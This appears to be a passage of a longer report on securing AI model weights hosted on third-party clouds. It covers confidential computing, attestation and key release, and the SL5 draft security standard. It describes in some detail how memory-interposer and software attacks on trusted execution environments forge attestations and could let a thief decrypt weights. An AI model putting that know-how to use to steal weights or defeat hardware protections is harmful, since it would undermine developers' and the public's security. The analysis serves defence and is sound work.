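METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review covered the risk from automated research, not the security of the weights.

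A full review would still fall well short of testing a cloud host. Reviewers assess a written report and can ask questions. They must be experts in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities. Anthropic may divide the work among specialists, but the policy does not require any of them to know how to attack a hypervisor. Reviewers would see nearly everything that Anthropic redacts from the public version, including most of the caveats about its controls, so they could at least find out whether Anthropic has seen its hosts' test results.

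### Other developers' commitments

Other developers' published commitments are less specific about which attackers should be unable to steal their weights. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires layered defences, strict access controls and third-party security audits for its more dangerous models. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 uses RAND's security levels, and recommends from about SL2 for models that could help make weapons to about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

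In 2025 Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The wording is so flexible that an outsider could hardly show that Meta had broken the promise. In August 2025 xAI, now part of SpaceX, claimed security sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor". A rival company's espionage team would fit that description, so Habryka's question would apply wherever xAI rented machines from someone else.

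Amazon both develops and hosts AI models. Its February 2025 framework cites the Nitro System as one of the protections for its own models, so Amazon relies on the same design it offers its tenants, but it can also test the layers beneath and read the results.

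## Two ways to depend less on the host: confidential computing and dedicated data centres

A developer that can't test its host's infrastructure can try to depend less on it. Confidential computing keeps the weights unreadable to the host while the model runs, and a dedicated data centre moves the model out of the shared cloud. Anthropic has co-written a design for confidential computing, and a task force that includes security engineers from leading AI developers has drafted a standard for dedicated facilities.

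### Serving a model that the host can't read

Cohere's *Security Model*, the AI developer's documentation for its encrypted service, points out that without confidential computing, the company that supplies the machines can read anything in their memory. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes how to prevent this. In their design, the model runs in a part of the machine that the chip seals off from everything else. Even the hypervisor can't read the memory there, and the chip turns off the debugging tools that could monitor it.

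Before deployment, the developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. The developer also builds a small loading program, which contains no secrets, and records its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. When a serving machine starts the program in a sealed environment, the hardware takes a fingerprint of what it has loaded, and the program generates a new pair of encryption keys. The hardware then signs a document, called the attestation, that contains the fingerprint and the public key.

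The program then sends the attestation to the service that holds the key to the weights. That service checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it encrypts the weights key with the new public key and sends back the result. Only the sealed environment has the matching private key, so the host can pass the message along but can't read it. The program can now decrypt the weights inside protected memory.

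The weights still have to get from the main processor to the accelerator. In the strictest arrangement, only the accelerator ever decrypts them, and the main processor passes along data it can't read. Alternatively, the main processor decrypts the weights in its own sealed environment and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so the developer has to trust both chips. An accelerator without confidential-computing features can also be connected to the main processor's environment, but the weights then travel between the chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is not fully secure.

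NVIDIA's current chips have these features. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Intel's and NVIDIA's protections together cover the weights on the main processor, on the link to the accelerator, in the accelerator's memory and on the links between accelerators. With the right software and settings, the protected system ran almost as fast as an unprotected one, so speed is no longer a strong reason to do without the protection on this hardware. The result may not hold for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

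Google announced confidential machines with NVIDIA's H100 accelerators in May 2025, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. In Amazon's equivalent, Nitro Enclaves, AWS's own hypervisor signs the attestation, whereas Intel and AMD processors sign theirs with keys that trace back to the chipmaker. A developer worried about AWS itself would therefore be relying on AWS to vouch for the machine.

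Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out design principles but do not describe how Anthropic serves Claude. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, forecasts with about 70% confidence that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. The main selling point would be the privacy of users' prompts, but the same protections could cover the weights.

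### What the developer still has to trust

Confidential computing removes some provider layers from the list of things that can expose the weights, but not all of them.

| Layer | With confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Storage service | Holds only encrypted weights, though a thief could keep the file in case a way to decrypt it appears later |
| Hypervisor and host operating system | Can't read the weights unless the chip has a flaw |
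| Control plane | Can't read the weights directly, but may be able to change who can use the key |
| Provider's key service | Still trusted, if it holds the key |
| Processor, accelerator and their firmware | Still trusted completely |
| Data-centre building and staff | Still trusted not to tamper with the hardware |

The developer's most important choice is where to keep the key. The cloud provider's key service is the easiest option, because it may already support attestation checks. But the provider could bypass the access policy and decrypt the weights, which defeats much of the purpose of confidential computing. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account could also decrypt them, by finding the encrypted file and editing the policy to give themselves access. A stolen signing key like the one Storm-0558 used could give a thief administrator access if the cloud's management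 services accepted tokens forged with it.

The developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, perhaps with a different provider. It then has to secure a connection across the internet and build the service well, which is hard. The third option is to generate the key inside the sealed environment and never let it leave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this, although they admit it is awkward on some current systems, which lack permanent storage inside the environment. For especially dangerous models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

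The design also protects only the copy of the model that serves users. If the developer trains the model on ordinary machines and keeps a backup, a thief can take the backup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside a sealed environment too or destroying the unencrypted copies as soon as the protected version is ready.

### Attacks on the memory modules

In 2025, three academic attacks showed how much confidential computing depends on the physical security of the building around the machine. In each, the attacker fits a small device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The devices cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the device for that attack costs under €50.

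The third attack, TEE.fail, extended the problem to DDR5, the memory in current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, so an attacker could carry it out during a visit to replace a faulty part.

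These attacks work because the chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result. An attacker who watches for repeats can work out secrets without breaking the encryption. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes. Server chips had to cover about a terabyte, so their designers gave up some protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to this weakness and concludes that only a hardware change can fix it.

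Chuang and colleagues used TEE.fail to extract an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. The key let them sign a false attestation for any machine. They could also borrow a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer to pass NVIDIA's check while running work on an accelerator with no protection.

A thief might not have to enter the host's data centre. They could buy a server with the same kind of processor, extract the processor's key at home, and forge an attestation that appears to come from the developer's loading program. If they could also reach the key service and obtain the encrypted file, the service would send them the key and they could decrypt the weights. A developer can block this by releasing the key only to specific processors that it knows are in a secure place. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services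 are adopting such checks, but an AI developer would need a trustworthy list of the processors in its host's buildings.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a cheap device that makes some of a server's writes to memory disappear. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, because the encryption confirms that data is genuine but not that it is current. On Intel machines, the researchers used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation. The device runs at full speed and takes minutes to fit, whereas the earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which someone might notice.

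Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no fix. However, AMD released patches in December 2025 for a different flaw that also required physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

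The exclusion is reasonable for a customer who worries mainly about hackers elsewhere on the internet. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist these attacks better than other places, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. But the host employs the guards and technicians, so guarding the building does little to protect a customer who worries about a bribed technician or the host's own management. Confidential computing was supposed to make trusting the host unnecessary, yet Chuang and colleagues advise users to make sure they trust their cloud.

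It still makes the theft harder. The thief would need both physical access to the server and control over its software, or an accomplice. A technician who can open a server may have no control over its software, and on AWS nobody can log in to the host. However, RAND requires sealed environments to resist physical attack at SL4 and SL5, and chipmakers say today's commercial products don't promise that.

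### Attacks that need only software

Confidential computing is supposed to withstand a hostile hypervisor. Three recent attacks on AMD's version, SEV-SNP, break that promise without anyone touching the machine.

*Mior* (2026) describes an attack that interferes with the chip's internal routing while the machine starts up. The security processor's instructions to switch on the memory protections go to a device the attacker controls, and the processor proceeds as if the protections were on. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change the protected memory, or forge attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software method for extracting the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that recovers data a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. AMD has assigned the flaw an official identifier.

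These attacks are more worrying than the interposers for a developer that fears foreign hackers, because a hacker could use them after breaking into the provider's systems from abroad. The hacker would first have to take over the hypervisor, which the Amsterdam researchers never fully did, and then exploit a flaw in that particular chip. Without confidential computing, taking over the hypervisor would be enough.

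Attestation shows which software a machine is running, but not where the machine is. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection so that the user checks a legitimate server but sends data to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems included Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp.

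### What a developer can test by itself

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish risks from the chips and the cloud from risks a developer adds through its own mistakes. They recommend security reviews and red-team exercises to address the developer's mistakes. Nearly all of this work takes place inside the tenancy, where the providers' public rules already allow testing.

A red team could request the weights key from the key service using an ordinary machine, or a sealed environment running in debug mode, and see whether the service refuses. It could start an old version of the loading program that has a known flaw but is still on the approved list. It could take over an administrator's account and try to edit the key policy. It could also attack the system that builds the loading program, since malicious code inserted there would be approved with the rest of the program.

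The chips are harder to test on a live cloud, but a developer can buy the same Intel, AMD or NVIDIA hardware and attack it in its own laboratory. It doesn't need the host's consent to run a hostile hypervisor or fit an interposer on its own server. Academic groups already do this on small budgets, and a developer with billions to spend on computing could pay for much more of it.

Laboratory tests have the same limitation as the contests for Hyper-V and KVM. They can show that a chip can be broken, but not whether a guard at the host's data centre would stop someone carrying an interposer, or whether the host has installed the latest firmware. They also don't help much with hardware that isn't on the open market, such as AWS's Nitro cards.

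Attestation partly makes up for this, because a developer can demand a new attestation every time a machine loads the weights. If the host changes the software after a successful test, the fingerprints should change too, unless the host forges the attestation, which it can do with a device costing less than $1,000.

### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, assumes a much stronger attacker than the chipmakers do. Version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026, describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They have years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion, and the infrastructure and existing access of a major state.

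The task force wants AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. This first draft therefore mainly covers what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. The contributors include Anthropic's Jason Clinton, who answered Habryka, and OpenAI's head of security, though the task force notes that being listed doesn't mean they endorse the draft.

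The protected network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can cover several sites, including an office in a city like San Francisco, but they must all meet the same standard. The sites communicate through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

The weights sit in smaller zones of this network called weight enclaves, each within a single building. Only code that the developer has tested and signed can run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers and AI agents run their experiments elsewhere on the network, in confined machines that can't reach the weights directly.

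Hardware limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. The task force hasn't settled on a limit. If copying out a two-terabyte model should take a year, for example, the limit would be about 63 kilobytes a second, roughly one two-thousandth of a one-gigabit connection. At four bytes per token (the short piece of text a model produces at each step), that allows about 16,000 tokens a second, enough for some 300 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. That is very few for a company that wants AI to do its research. The draft's suggestions for saving bandwidth include discarding a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave.

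The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence. They have no windows, unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices. They have interlocking doors and shielding to block radio signals that could reveal what the machines are doing. Only people with the highest of five levels of vetting may enter without an escort, and even they may not enter alone.

The draft also asks for better accelerators than developers can buy today. These accelerators should block the host machine from their memory without relying on the main processor, encrypt everything they send to one another, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. NVIDIA's Blackwell falls short because its isolation depends on the main processor's sealed environment, which TEE.fail attacks. Another gap is that a hostile host could combine several permitted operations to leak data that none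 of them would leak alone. Developers have to press chipmakers for these features early because they can't be added after a chip is designed. The task force lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

### Testing and cloud hosts in the draft

The draft is meant to defend against the world's best hackers, but it contains few instructions to test systems by hacking them. It builds on a US government catalogue of security controls, and one of the controls it selects requires tests of whether data can leak out, as often as the developer chooses. The developer also has to check a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, to confirm that the host can't read their memory, that their attestations are valid and that they reject unsigned firmware. Other controls cover inspection for counterfeit or altered parts.

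The draft has no separate control for penetration testing or red-teaming, probably because it is incomplete. It mentions penetration testing only in background text that the task force copied from the government catalogue, as one possible technique among many. The full standard will build on a US military standard that incorporates FedRAMP's requirements for its most sensitive systems, so it may inherit a testing rule. But FedRAMP now lets providers decide how often to test and what to include, which would be a weak rule for facilities that have to withstand a billion-dollar operation.

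The developer's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that the building meets the standard. The task force asks whether self-certification gives any real assurance compared with government accreditation. A future version of the standard could require an independent red team as one way to address this.

The draft doesn't explicitly ban or permit cloud hosts, but its rules exclude an ordinary shared cloud. Nothing on the protected network may connect to the internet, and a public control plane serves customers over the internet. Any system with network access to the weights has to be inside the secured area, and the host's technicians would need vetting or an escort. A provider could still build and run a separate, isolated site for one developer. This is plausible because Amazon, Microsoft and Google already operate isolated clouds for American classified work. The developer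 would still need a contract that lets its red team attack the site.

### Whether a dedicated facility makes every layer testable

Moving into a dedicated building changes who can give permission for penetration testing. The extent of the change depends on whether the developer owns or leases the building.

| Layer | Who can authorise a test if the developer owns the site | Who else has to agree if it leases the site |
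|---|---|---|
| Network and host software | The developer | The operator, if it runs the machines |
| Building and guards | The developer | The landlord |
| Site staff | The developer, for its own employees | Their employer |
| Accelerators and firmware | The developer, for the chips it owns and within its licences | The owner of the chips |
| Chip factories and deliveries | The manufacturer and the carriers | The same companies |

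Leasing is the more likely arrangement, and Anthropic Direct already depends on it. If Anthropic wants to send a red team into the building, it should have the lease permit this before it signs. A partner building a site for a single tenant has much less reason to refuse than a cloud provider, because the testers couldn't harm any other customer.

Even a developer that owns everything on the site can't test the whole supply chain. It can examine the chips it receives, and perhaps find a hidden modification, but it has no right to break into the factory to see whether a spy could tamper with chips there. For the supply chain, the draft relies on inspections, multiple suppliers and contracts that hold subcontractors to the same security requirements.

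Permission to test is also useful only if the testers are skilled enough. A bank's threat-led test costs up to €500,000, and the draft's attacker can spend about two thousand times that. A private red team can still find a badly guarded door or a mistake in the bandwidth limiter, and it can start with inside help that a real attacker would have to work to get. But if the team fails to steal the weights, the developer learns little about whether a thousand better-equipped people would also fail.

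Intelligence agencies are the obvious alternative. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, suggested that the US government support red-teaming by its intelligence community. Agencies have people who do this kind of work against foreign targets. But they also have reasons to hold back. Using their best methods in a test would reveal them to a private company, and they might prefer to keep a previously unknown flaw secret for their own operations. Even if an agency tested every layer, its report might be classified and the developer allowed to read only part of it.

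### What isolation costs

The draft sets no budget, but its effects on daily work are severe. Training across several sites might become impossible, because weight enclaves can't connect directly and large transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. The task force suggests one speculative workaround, where sites train separately and exchange updates once a day by physical delivery. It asks for evidence that long-distance connections can be made safe enough, which might let it relax the rule.

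Staffing is just as difficult. Thiergart said in the talk that American security clearances are too slow for the AI industry, that strict compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much, and that engineers don't want to move to the desert to be near a data centre. Many of these engineers aren't US citizens. The draft proposes private background checks and secure offices in cities, but says that private vetting may not be good enough and that the government might have to help.

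Developers were far from the task force's goal when it began its work. Thiergart estimated informally in May 2025 that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might be meeting some SL4 requirements. That estimate is now a year and a half old.

Isolation conflicts most with selling access to the model. The draft is designed mainly for a company whose AI has nearly automated AI research, and it assumes that the company earns more by using such a model for its own research than by serving it to customers. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could serve a model at all under SL5. A company with cloud commitments as large as Anthropic's would probably keep its strongest model in the isolated facility and serve weaker ones from rented computers. If it later decided to sell access to the strongest model too, it would have to copy the weights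 back onto its hosts' machines, where confidential computing would be the main protection against the hosts reading them.
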